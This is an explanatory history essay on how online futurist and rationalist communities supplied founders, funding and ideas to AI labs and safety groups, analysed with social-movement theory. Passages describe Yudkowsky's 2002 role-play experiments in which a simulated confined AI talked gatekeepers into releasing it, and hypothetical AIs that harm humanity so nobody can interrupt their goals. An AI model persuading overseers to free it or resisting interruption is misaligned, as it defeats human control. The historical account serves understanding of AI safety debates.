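# How online futurist communities supplied people, money and ideas to AI labs and AI safety organizations

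## The communities, the labs and the tools of movement research

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. All three set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any mental task a human can. In May 2023 their chief executives signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That fear is older than the companies. A few small communities began arguing about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every mental ability, in a journal in the late 1980s and online in the 1990s. Some of their members and donors, including people who feared superintelligence, later helped to found, fund and staff the labs, which are now trying to build it. The same communities built most of the early organizations in AI safety, the research and advocacy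 meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control.

The first of these communities was the Extropians, who gathered around a journal and then a mailing list. They were transhumanists, meaning they wanted technology to lift human limits on lifespan and intelligence, and most were libertarians. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started SL4, a narrower list for people who already took superintelligence seriously. Its name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. He and two donors set up a nonprofit for his work, the Singularity Institute, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

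The rationalist community formed around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers discussed errors in human reasoning and, often, AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its founders first focused on global poverty, but the movement later made AI one of its main causes because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

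DeepMind started as a small London company and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI started as a nonprofit with pledges from technology investors, and later added a commercial arm. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and presented it as a company organized around safety.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Max More and Tom Bell publish the first issue of *Extropy*; the mailing list follows in 1991 |
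| 2000 | The Singularity Institute opens, and SL4 starts at about the same time |
| 2006 | Overcoming Bias goes online |
| 2009 | LessWrong splits off as a site of its own |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 2011 | Organizers in Oxford settle on the name "effective altruism" |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| 2015 | OpenAI launches |
| 2021 | Anthropic launches |

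### People, money and ideas

Here, a pipeline is a repeated and documented route by which people, money or ideas pass from a community into organizations. People, money and ideas leave different kinds of evidence, and these differ in what they can prove.

People are easier to trace than money or ideas because mailing lists and blogs keep dated posts under real names. A reader can check, for example, that Shane Legg was writing on SL4 years before he helped found DeepMind. Such a post shows that he was there and what he thought at the time, but not that he got the idea from the list.

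Researchers can trace money through grant records, which give an amount, a date and usually a stated purpose. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, publicly disclosed its 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI. Private investments are harder to trace, and for some the only evidence is a company announcement or someone's recollection.

Ideas are harder to trace than people or money. Similar wording in a blog post and a company charter could mean that one writer borrowed from the other, or that both had read the same novels. The best evidence is testimony, preferably from before the outcome. For example, in early 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, its co-founder Sam Altman recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on his blog. Testimony from years later is weaker because founders have reasons to simplify their origin stories, and communities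 have reasons to claim famous alumni.

Even a perfect record of the flows of people, money and ideas would not show whether the communities caused the labs to form. An existing obsession with thinking machines might lead someone both to join a mailing list and, ten years later, to start a company. Without a particular donor, an organization might easily have found other money. People also tend to trace the histories of only the labs that exist. Sociologists know this last problem well. Walker (2015), in *Beyond Channeling and Professionalization*, reports the complaint that research on movement outcomes selects successful campaigns and so has nothing to compare them with. For the labs, the missing comparison cases are the many list members who founded nothing and the AI companies that grew up without ties to these communities.

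### From grievances to resources

Sociologists long explained social movements by their members' grievances. McCarthy and Zald (1973), in *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, called this the classical model. In it, people who share a complaint talk to one another, find leaders, and supply the money and labor themselves. McCarthy and Zald thought the model fitted few American movements of the 1960s, because foundations, churches and government were paying for much of the activity and activists could make a living at it. Their alternative, resource mobilization, starts with who controls money and time.

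McCarthy and Zald describe a "professional" movement as one that has full-time leaders, draws much of its money from outside the group it claims to represent, and has few members, or members who are only names on a list. Its leaders present themselves as speaking for a constituency and lobby on its behalf. Outside money lets paid staff replace volunteers. It also leaves the intended beneficiaries without control, because they don't supply the funds and so can't withhold them. McCarthy and Zald borrowed a cynical illustration from the economist Gordon Tullock, in which donors to a famine charity cannot see the food arrive, so the charity's most important product is a set of before-and-after photographs.

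Four years later, *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) turned the argument into definitions and hypotheses. It defines a social movement as a set of preferences in a population for changing society, and a movement organization as a formal body that adopts those preferences as its goals and tries to achieve them. Adherents believe in the goals, constituents give money or time, and "conscience constituents" give although they will not benefit directly. The paper hypothesizes that organizations multiply as sympathetic outsiders have more to spend, however poor the beneficiaries are. Grievances can even develop after a campaign has begun. American pensioners joined groups lobbying for Medicare only after the bill was before Congress, and a body created by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organized them.

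AI safety fits McCarthy and Zald's theory in that a few wealthy technology donors paid for much of the early work, well before the wider public took an interest. But a donor who expects superintelligence to kill everyone is also trying to save himself, so he is a beneficiary and not just a conscience constituent, which the theory doesn't fit well. It fits the labs even less well because they have customers and investors. It can describe the pressures on a firm with a public mission, but McCarthy and Zald built it for advocacy groups.

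### What happens to movement organizations as they age

Robert Michels studied the German Social Democrats before the First World War and found that a small group of officials controlled a party devoted to democracy. He argued that a mass membership can't run a party day by day, so it appoints people who can. These officials gain skills, information and control of the party press, and they come to depend on the party's survival for their livelihoods, which makes them cautious. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. The reference entry *goals-displacement* also credits him with first noticing that organizations replace their original goals with others, often ones that suit their employees.

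By the 1960s this had become the standard account, attributed to Max Weber as well as Michels: a movement organization finds a secure base, a bureaucracy replaces its charismatic founder, and it accommodates itself to society. Zald and Ash (1966), in *Social Movement Organizations*, treated this as one possibility among several. They argued that an organization responds to changes in public sentiment, to rival organizations, and to its own success or failure, and that it may become more conservative or more radical, split, merge or disappear. The possibility of splitting is relevant to the history of AI safety, where organizations have often split and the splits have sometimes produced new labs.

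Philip Selznick described a different route to change in his 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency for dams and regional development. The agency needed local support, so it gave the established farm organizations and agricultural colleges a part in its farm program. These groups stopped being a threat, but they also bent the program toward the interests of better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an institution gains legitimacy or stability by absorbing critics or outsiders. He distinguished cases where the newcomers get real power from cases where they get only a share of the responsibility. That distinction matters when a lab hires its critics. *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015) reprints a talk Selznick gave fifty years after the book, in which he was still warning against separating an organization's means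 from its moral ends.

Michels and Selznick were mostly critical of paid officials. Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 comparison of American pro-choice organizations was more favorable. She distinguished the entrepreneurs who start organizations from the professionals who make careers in them, and found that professionals tend to formalize organizations by introducing membership lists, voting rules and governance structures. According to the lecture slides *Organizational Issues* (2014), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, she concluded that formal, professional organizations stay stable in bad times and make coalitions easier, while their tactics move toward institutional channels. The equivalent in AI safety is the inside route of seeking change through jobs in labs, expert advice and contact with officials rather than through public campaigning. But *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences*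 (2012), which examines both sides of the abortion conflict online, associates professionalization with less tactical and strategic innovation.

In 1986, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied who pays for a movement's professionals by matching newspaper data on US civil rights protests with data on grants. Black mobilization came before the outside money, so patrons cannot have started it. Once the money arrived, it went mostly to moderate and professional groups, and Jenkins and Eckert concluded that it "channeled" organizations in a moderate direction. The University of Wisconsin–Madison slides include two findings that people often leave out when they cite the study. Some grants went to known militants, apparently to help them, and the funding did not seem to distract the movement from its Black Power agenda.

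Walker describes two common explanations of how channeling works. Wealthy foundations may prefer moderates because moderates leave the social order alone. Or recipients may moderate themselves, because they need the next grant and only a well-staffed office can meet the reporting requirements. Walker thinks researchers have relied too heavily on both. He cites work on sustainable forestry in which foundations passed over groups that might have boycotted timber companies, but built a certification system that changed the industry. Funders can make a movement's organizations more moderate and still achieve much of what the movement wanted.

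Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (1983) describes three pressures that make organizations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from those who control resources. Mimetic pressure is the temptation to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from professionals who trained in the same places and carry the same habits from job to job. Frontier labs seem to be exposed to all three, since they have similar investors, face great uncertainty and draw on a shared pool of researchers.

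The last tool is the concept of a radical-flank effect. A movement's radical flank is the part with more extreme demands or tactics than the mainstream, and a radical-flank effect is a change it causes in how the moderates fare. The effect can be positive, when the threat of disruption makes the moderates seem like better people to negotiate with, or negative, when a backlash hurts the whole movement. Experimenters have since tried to measure the effect directly.

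### Three claims and their tests

Writers on this history tend to claim that the community became a profession, that its organizations drifted from their missions, and that its radicals help or hurt its moderates. Each claim is easy to illustrate with anecdotes, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence.

Professionalization is the replacement of volunteers by paid staff, formal training and institutional funding. The evidence for it would be paid staff doing a rising share of the work, people making a career of moving between safety jobs, courses that lead to those jobs, and boards and written rules replacing a founder's decisions. Growth alone is not enough, since the numbers of volunteers and staff can rise together. Robert Kleidman's 1994 study found that professionals had varying effects on volunteer activity, according to a summary in *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison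 reading list. The evidence against professionalization would be that volunteers still did the central work, or that this work had been a paid job from the start. The second is a real possibility, because the Singularity Institute existed to support one man's research. Some scholars describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs and policy aims, but such a network can exist with hardly any paid staff.

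Mission drift, which sociologists usually call goal displacement or goal transformation, occurs when an organization's working goals move away from its stated founding goals. To test for it, researchers need a written record of the founding goals and evidence of what the organization works toward now. That evidence can come from its budget, its staffing and, above all, its choices when the founding goals conflicted with its own growth. Repeatedly choosing growth would support the claim of mission drift. A change of method would not, if the organization can show that the new method serves the founding goals and if it gives up money or advantage when they conflict with those goals.

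Changes in the wording of a lab's charter are weaker evidence that its goals have changed than they seem. *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014) found that the mission statements of a nonprofit's peers predicted later changes in its own. A lab may rewrite its charter to imitate its peers, and it may also drift far from its original goals without changing the charter.

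Evidence of a radical-flank effect would be a change in moderates' funding, access or public support that follows radical action and is absent or smaller where the audience never encountered the radicals. If moderates gained just as much before the radicals appeared, or in places without any, the claim fails. Timing alone can't establish the effect for AI, because protests and alarming new models have tended to arrive together.

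### The March of Dimes

The standard example of an organization that outlived its purpose is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later the March of Dimes, which Franklin Roosevelt created in 1938. Its mission, which Baghdady and Maddock quote in *Marching to a Different Mission* (2008), was "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio. According to the March of Dimes' own history, it had 3,100 local chapters by the early 1950s, run almost entirely by volunteers. It funded Jonas Salk's vaccine and a 1954 field trial involving 1.8 million schoolchildren. The vaccine was licensed on April 12, 1955, and polio cases soon fell steeply.

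David Sills published *The Volunteers*, his study of the foundation, in 1957. By then the foundation had nearly reached its goal, but it still had a large, devoted workforce. On July 22, 1958, it announced that it would now work to prevent birth defects. McCarthy and Zald cite Sills's book for what sociologists call goal succession, in which an organization that has reached its goal finds another to justify carrying on.

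Some evidence suggests that this was drift. The foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, had been preparing the next move for five years, so he began before the vaccine trial. The foundation also used opinion polls to choose its new cause, as a business might to choose a product. The Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal* takes the strict view that managers should disband an organization once it fulfills its mission, using the March of Dimes as its example.

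The change still looks more like adaptation than drift under the tests above. The foundation had largely achieved its written goal before it took up another, and it announced the change openly, so donors and volunteers could leave, and many did. Baghdady and Maddock report that it first broadened its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support, then recovered after narrowing its work to birth defects. It also did not abandon the polio patients it had promised to help. A January 1960 newspaper column in the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers describes their continuing care alongside the new program. O'Connor plainly wanted his organization to survive, but nearly every organization wants that, so it can't be what separates drift from adaptation. It would have been drift if the foundation had raised money for polio in 1950, while the epidemics continued, and spent it on something else.

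Nobody has shown how to keep a superintelligence under control, so AI safety has no equivalent of the vaccine license. A lab or safety group that changes its working goals can't say it finished the old ones, so it has to argue that the new work serves the original purpose. Outsiders have to judge that argument before the outcome is known.

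## 1988 to 2004: the Extropian and SL4 mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

Max More, a British philosophy student, met Tom Bell while working on a doctorate in Los Angeles, and in 1988 they started the journal *Extropy*. More had already become the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American organization that freezes the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Few people in Britain wanted to discuss such ideas. "They thought I was too weird," he told The Observer (1995). The journal, and from 1991 the email list, gave people like him a place to discuss them.

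When the list moved to a new server in July 1996, More posted its creed for newer subscribers. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) named five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The first two meant longer lives, greater intelligence and eventually the settlement of space. Spontaneous order meant voluntary coordination, above all through free markets. AI was among many technologies More considered promising, including genetic engineering and virtual reality. He mentioned only in passing that "some of us" expected the Singularity, a time of change so fast that nobody can foresee what lies beyond it. He favored developing powerful technologies carefully but expressed little fear, writing that innovation "excites rather than frightens us."

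The creed also rejected "central control by self-proclaimed experts." Subscribers to the list disputed whether this made the Extropians libertarians by definition. In October 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom told the list that he was planning a British transhumanist association (Bostrom 1997, *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*). He asked whether the Extropian principles didn't at least include "something broadly like libertarianism." A few days later, in the same thread, More (1997) maintained that the principles conveyed shared attitudes and values, not beliefs about the best political institutions. Bostrom's question was fair, since More's recommended reading included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*.

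The community was small. It grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around 1990, according to *The Subculture*, a chapter of an online book. Traffic on the list varied a lot. In one quiet spell, 21 people posted 24 messages, according to figures that NetSurfer (1994) passed on in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*. The journal had a larger audience. In *The Extropian Creed*, a critical essay on the movement, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that the journal had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

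### How the lists found and sorted people

People could join the Extropian mailing list by emailing a single line containing their address to a mailing program (More, 1997, *Extropy Institute information*). Membership of the Extropy Institute, the nonprofit that ran the list, was separate. It cost Americans $30 a year and included a newsletter and conference discounts. The institute welcomed "all who share our goals, not just professional scientists." It also ran local lists for San Francisco, Los Angeles and the East Coast, and held conferences where people who had argued by email could meet in person. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote speech at the 1995 conference.

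From 1996 the list had a public archive, so newcomers could read months of argument before posting. Members also used archives to recruit for other lists. In April 2001, a subscriber posting as Arctic Fox directed people who wanted to know about an open-source AI project to the SL4 archive (*Re: Making HAL Your Pal*).

On a list like this, people knew one another mostly by their posts. Yudkowsky had no degree and was twenty when he helped found the Singularity Institute. Within a year, Goertzel and Eric Drexler, the best-known writer on nanotechnology, had endorsed his long manuscript on AI design. A university department or research foundation would probably not have read it. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), a summary of an essay by a former administrator of the list, describes the list as a place where people with different assumptions "stress-tested" one another's ideas. The administrator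 also traces Bitcoin, prediction markets and rationalism to the Extropians, but he presents his own philosophy as a successor to theirs, so he has a reason to overstate their influence.

SL4 narrowed the audience further. Its first message went out on February 6, 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Superintelligence had been one topic among several on the Extropians list, alongside life extension, encryption and tax. SL4 members already agreed that it was worth discussing, so they could start with how to build it and what it would do. The narrower list made it easier to find collaborators, but it also meant that few members doubted the premise.

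Several Extropians became important later. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, which Sam Altman recommended before OpenAI's launch. Wei Dai, a programmer who proposed an early form of digital money, became a regular on LessWrong and still hosts copies of both mailing lists' archives. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces a roster of eleven notable members, including Julian Assange and the Bitcoin pioneer Hal Finney. Such rosters make the mailing list look more productive than it was, since they include people like Minsky and Drexler, who were well known before it existed.

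### From hastening superintelligence to Friendly AI

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the Singularity its modern form in a 1993 essay. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterward. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed a mechanism in the 1960s, in which a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one, which could do the same again.

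Yudkowsky made this mechanism, recursive self-improvement, the center of his thinking. He called a program built to begin the process a "seed AI." It would improve its own code, and the improved version would find changes that its predecessor could not. It could also run on more hardware, and transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) concluded that AIs might pass the human level "enormously" and "very quickly." But the argument has a gap, because progress would level off if improvements became harder to find faster than the program got better at finding them. Disagreement over this point came up in nearly every argument on the lists.

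At first Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. On January 1, 2000, he posted "The Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists, including the Extropians' list. That September Natasha Vita-More, a leading Extropian, asked whether his new institute meant to study the Singularity or to "exercise a belief system." He replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence" (Atkins 2000, *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*). He added that the analysis was done, that no other known course of action was nearly as promising, and that "time is valuable."

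At some point between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky stopped assuming that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. Timelines describes this change, which he called his "naturalistic awakening," as the realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The old assumption was a reason to build superintelligence quickly. But intelligence makes an AI better at reaching its goals, whatever they are, so rushing to build a superintelligence with the wrong goals would bring disaster sooner.

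The archived messages suggest a gradual change. By October 2000 Yudkowsky was already trying to interest established researchers in "friendly AI." Atkins (2000), in *Re: JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!*, thought the list deserved some credit for making "at least _some_ of them" more alert to the issue. Minsky had attended Yudkowsky's talk on the subject and offered an example in which an AI told to solve the Goldbach conjecture wipes out humanity so that nobody can interrupt it. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, considered this an elementary stage of the problem and wrote of Minsky, "I've written him off unless something new pops up." Eight months later, *Creating Friendly AI* included a very similar example, in which an AI working on the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware.

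In that manuscript he defined a Friendly AI as one that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He ruled out any method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because a self-improving AI would outgrow both. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold such an AI by force. A list of commands would not be enough, since nobody can foresee every situation. The AI would have to understand what its programmers were trying to achieve and correct their mistakes.

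Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer deaths, but they disagree about which side is safer. A Friendly AI running the traffic would find out which side is safer and direct the cars there. The example is easy because the parties share a goal, and Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of a real controversy that people had argued entirely in those terms.

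In 2002 Yudkowsky ran two role-playing experiments to answer the objection that people could simply keep a dangerous AI locked up. In each, he played a confined AI in a text conversation, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. Both gatekeepers let him out. The second was David McFadzean, who had run the Extropians list. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, and two volunteers are not much evidence about how a trained guard would behave. He wanted to make the narrower point that if a person can talk his way out, a superintelligence probably could too.

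In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an answer to the question of whose values the AI should have, which he first called Collective Volition and later Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The first superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agree rather than on what people want now. The aim was to stop the programmers from imposing their own morality on everyone else, but someone still has to choose how the AI improves people's wishes and how much agreement is enough, and those choices could decide the outcome.

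The institute still aimed to build superintelligence after the reversal. In its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, it gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." In its first bulletin, published in *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), the institute told readers that "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence." It also said it would start no project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity, a condition Yudkowsky had not set in September 2000.

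### Paying for one researcher

The institute's first money came from a couple who had met on the Extropians list. In *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Atkins (2000) told the list that she had subscribed since late 1998 and had met her husband, Brian, there. She had moved from Germany to the United States in July 2000, the same month that she, Brian and Yudkowsky founded the institute. By her own account she had been "just a lurker" who hardly ever posted, so the list reached willing donors beyond the people who argued on it.

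They paid for Yudkowsky's research fellowship of $24,000 a year plus rent-free housing on property they owned. In November 2002 Brian Atkins announced that personal financial problems had forced them to stop. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, reported that another donor had given enough for four months. After that he would live on his savings, and if they ran low he would look for a job that left him some energy for the work, which he would consider a failure.

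In his message he also considered who might fund him. Big foundations had narrow interests and slow funding cycles, he wrote, and their committee members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other." He preferred small foundations whose one or two founders could decide quickly without answering to anyone, and he thought individuals were the most likely source of all. He was right about individuals. Three years later, the investor Peter Thiel began matching donations to the institute. But an organization that depends on a few people can also lose its income quickly, as the Atkinses' withdrawal had already shown.

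The May 2004 bulletin shows how little money there was. Emerson, the new executive director, was looking for major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, so the appeal could raise at most $20,000, all of it for "a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky." The first matching donor had pledged $2,000. One-time gifts for March and April came to $8,600, including $7,000 from Edwin Evans. Five other donors gave a combined $280 a month.

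In the same bulletin, the institute announced that its central project would "produce the world's first artificial general intelligence." The team so far was Yudkowsky and one other person. An earlier project, a programming language called Flare, had ended in 2003. The institute thanked nine volunteers and held a planning meeting in a chat room every Sunday evening. It also wanted designers and writers for a website called "3 Laws Unsafe," timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*.

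The institute's research was a paid job from the beginning, though the pay was low and the job insecure. Volunteers helped with outreach and organizing. The work was not yet a profession, because it had no second employer, no training route, and too little income to promise anyone a career.

### Goertzel, Legg and the term AGI

Goertzel was trying to build general intelligence commercially. His company, Webmind, had designed a program to have general intelligence and self-awareness, and had written much of the code. Goertzel (2001) called this program "Real AI" in *Webmind*. He and Yudkowsky traded comments on SL4 in 2000. Goertzel expected an AI's intelligence to grow slowly within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped either to change Goertzel's mind or to get him to agree that it made sense "to overdesign" for a much faster rise in intelligence.

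Shane Legg, a New Zealander who later co-founded DeepMind, worked at Goertzel's company in this period. He has since credited a talk Yudkowsky gave there in 2000 with making him take superintelligence seriously. His recollection is consistent with the archives, which show contact between Yudkowsky and Goertzel. Legg's next job was at Peter Voss's AI company, a2i2, where the former list administrator worked with both men between 2001 and 2003, according to *The Future Is Extropian*.

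Around 2002 Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities. Its working title was "Real AI," which Goertzel thought too provocative, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence." Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the other suggestions less.

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase before Legg, in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could do the work of a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. Goertzel learned of the article only years later, so he and Legg seem to have arrived at the phrase independently of Gubrud. Their version spread first through Goertzel's circle. An AGI mailing list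 existed by May 2003, and a year later the Singularity Institute was using the term in its fundraising. The labs took the term from this group, but it is harder to show that they also took its arguments.

### Hibbard's case for public regulation

On May 9, 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent the AGI and SL4 lists a critique of the institute's guidelines. The exchange that followed is probably the first recorded dispute over whether experts or the public should make AI safe.

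Hibbard (2003) began *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* by arguing for government regulation. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress produced would be "completely unworkable." He had also argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard thought this put far too much trust in individuals. Researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, but the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Corporations and governments would own those computers and give their AIs their own values, which Hibbard took to be profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. "Only a strong public movement driving government regulation" could make these AIs serve everyone, he argued.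 He wanted an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules.

His technical objections led him to the same conclusion. The guidelines relied on words such as "valid," "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. The full definition of friendliness required the AI to understand most of humanity, which only a superintelligence could do. Until the AI became superintelligent, its programmers would choose what it learned from, and Hibbard expected their employers to dictate that choice.

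Yudkowsky (2003) replied point by point the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He doubted the good intentions and competence of governments too, but his main argument was about accidents. "There are few people who want to destroy the world on purpose," he wrote. He argued that if nobody knows how to give an AI any values reliably, a struggle over which values to give it is "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide," and that choosing a fair set is comparatively easy once somebody does know how. He said he could not write rules that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem well enough to have written the rules themselves. He answered "No way. Not a chance" to the idea of enforcing Friendly AI on an unwilling developer.

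He then listed six assumptions that he believed Hibbard was making, and rejected them all:

- AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power depends on the computing resources behind it, since everyone has much the same theory.
- AIs improve gradually across society, and no first AI leaps ahead.
- Giving an AI a chosen morality is easy.
- Government workers can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe.
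- Conflicts of interest over AI matter more than differences in developers' competence.

Goertzel suggested that a key point was the speed of the Singularity, and much of the dispute does depend on it. If AIs improve over decades, a government has time to see harm, write rules and correct them, but if one program goes from ordinary to superhuman in days, an inspector who arrives afterward is useless. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying he might treat powerful programs that could not rapidly improve themselves as "ordinary politics," though they weren't the kind of AI he worried about.

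But a fast takeoff would not have answered Hibbard's point about ownership, because somebody must build and pay for the first AI too. Yudkowsky's answer relied on the builders' character. He found it hard to believe that anyone capable of creating a Friendly AI would use the skill for something "so small and mean" as profit or power, and he assured Hibbard that he himself was not for sale. Hibbard's argument was stronger. A researcher's integrity does not determine what the company that owns the computers will do, and the strongest AI systems now belong to a few very large companies. Yudkowsky's technical point also still holds, since no regulator can yet determine a model's values from its design. Two decades later, he himself was calling on governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

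The institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. He remained unhappy with the debate, and later accused the institute of "contempt for the democratic process," comparing its supporters with Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. The institute kept looking for experts. On April 30, nine days before Hibbard's critique, Yudkowsky had told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers," whom he hoped to attract by writing a book about rationality.

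## 2005 to 2014: LessWrong, the Singularity Summit and the founding of DeepMind

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, met Yudkowsky in 2005 at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit that Drexler had helped start. Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had guessed that his most likely patron was a rich individual who could decide quickly, and Thiel fit that description. Thiel began matching other people's gifts to the Singularity Institute, and MIRI later listed his foundation among its largest donors, with about $1.6 million in gifts. The institute, which had hoped to raise $20,000 in the spring of 2004, could now hire staff and put on a conference.

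The institute first held the conference, the Singularity Summit, at Stanford University in May 2006 with Thiel's support. The main speaker was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before. Drexler, More and Yudkowsky also spoke, as did skeptics such as the environmental writer Bill McKibben. The Summit ran every year until 2012, when the institute sold it to Singularity University, a school for executives that Kurzweil had co-founded. Would-be founders could meet venture investors at the Summit, as well as the kind of like-minded people they could already find on mailing lists.

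Goertzel, a regular speaker, praised the institute for inviting people who disagreed with it. In an October 2010 post on the think tank IEET's website, he credited the Summits with a major role in advancing society's thinking about the future. He was not a neutral judge, since the institute and his company Novamente had jointly provided the seed money for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in 2008. In the same year, the institute's chief researcher was telling AGI developers like Goertzel to stop their work.

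### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Yudkowsky ended up writing his planned book about rationality as a blog. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 with backing from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research center at Oxford, and Yudkowsky posted there almost daily for more than two years. Readers call these several hundred posts the Sequences. They start with psychological biases and how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief, then cover evolution, quantum physics and ethics, with AI as a recurring example. A reader who followed them in order spent months learning to distrust their intuitions before reaching the strangest claims about superintelligence. One commenter complained in 2008 that the blog had published hundreds of posts on "Friendly AI" without one that explained the term.

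LessWrong opened in early 2009. Any member could post, and readers could vote posts and comments up or down. It reached people the mailing lists never had. By June 2010, followers of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that later became important to effective altruism, were asking it about donating to the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) acknowledges that its writer knew about the issue only from the two blogs and from talking with the institute's president, Michael Vassar. He was interested in the community partly because so many of its members thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible.

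Yudkowsky's most popular recruiting tool was a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published online in 122 chapters from 2010 to 2015. In his version, a scientist has raised Harry, who runs experiments on magic when he arrives at the school. The story was free to read and did not mention the institute, but Yudkowsky used his notes to readers to advertise meetups, workshops and job openings. LessWrong's reader surveys in the early 2010s showed that the novel was one of the most common ways people had found the site.

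Readers then got to know each other at local meetups, which were held in dozens of cities by 2012. That year Julia Galef, Anna Salamon and others founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught the blog's ideas in workshops that lasted several days and cost most participants a few thousand dollars. A newcomer who started with fan fiction could now go on to read the website, attend monthly meetups and a workshop in California, and perhaps get a job.

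In a conversation about MIRI's strategy that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, Yudkowsky said he was trying to gather "a community of people who do research work" more than a set of people who would influence others. The blogs later supplied many such people to safety organizations but contributed less to DeepMind. Legg had known Yudkowsky since 2000, six years before Overcoming Bias existed, and Hassabis came to the Summit through Legg.

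### The debate over speed

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, the two main writers on Overcoming Bias, argued for weeks about how fast an AI could improve itself. They later collected the posts in a book as the "AI-Foom Debate," where "foom" means a sudden jump in ability.

Yudkowsky inferred from evolution that small improvements near the human level can produce enormous gains in ability. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce an ape's brain and only a few million more to produce a human one, by fairly small changes to the same design. People have used their intelligence to improve their tools and knowledge, but they have never been able to rewrite their own minds as a seed AI would. One project might therefore go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, too fast for anyone to catch up.

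Hanson, an economist, also expected an abrupt change. By his estimates, the world economy had doubled about every thousand years under farming and then about every fifteen years under industry, and another shift of that size could make it double within weeks. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together. Farmers and factory owners had never kept their gains to themselves, because they traded with others, depended on other people's tools and could not stop neighbors from copying them. He thought intelligence consists mostly of a huge number of small skills and facts, which no single team could assemble.

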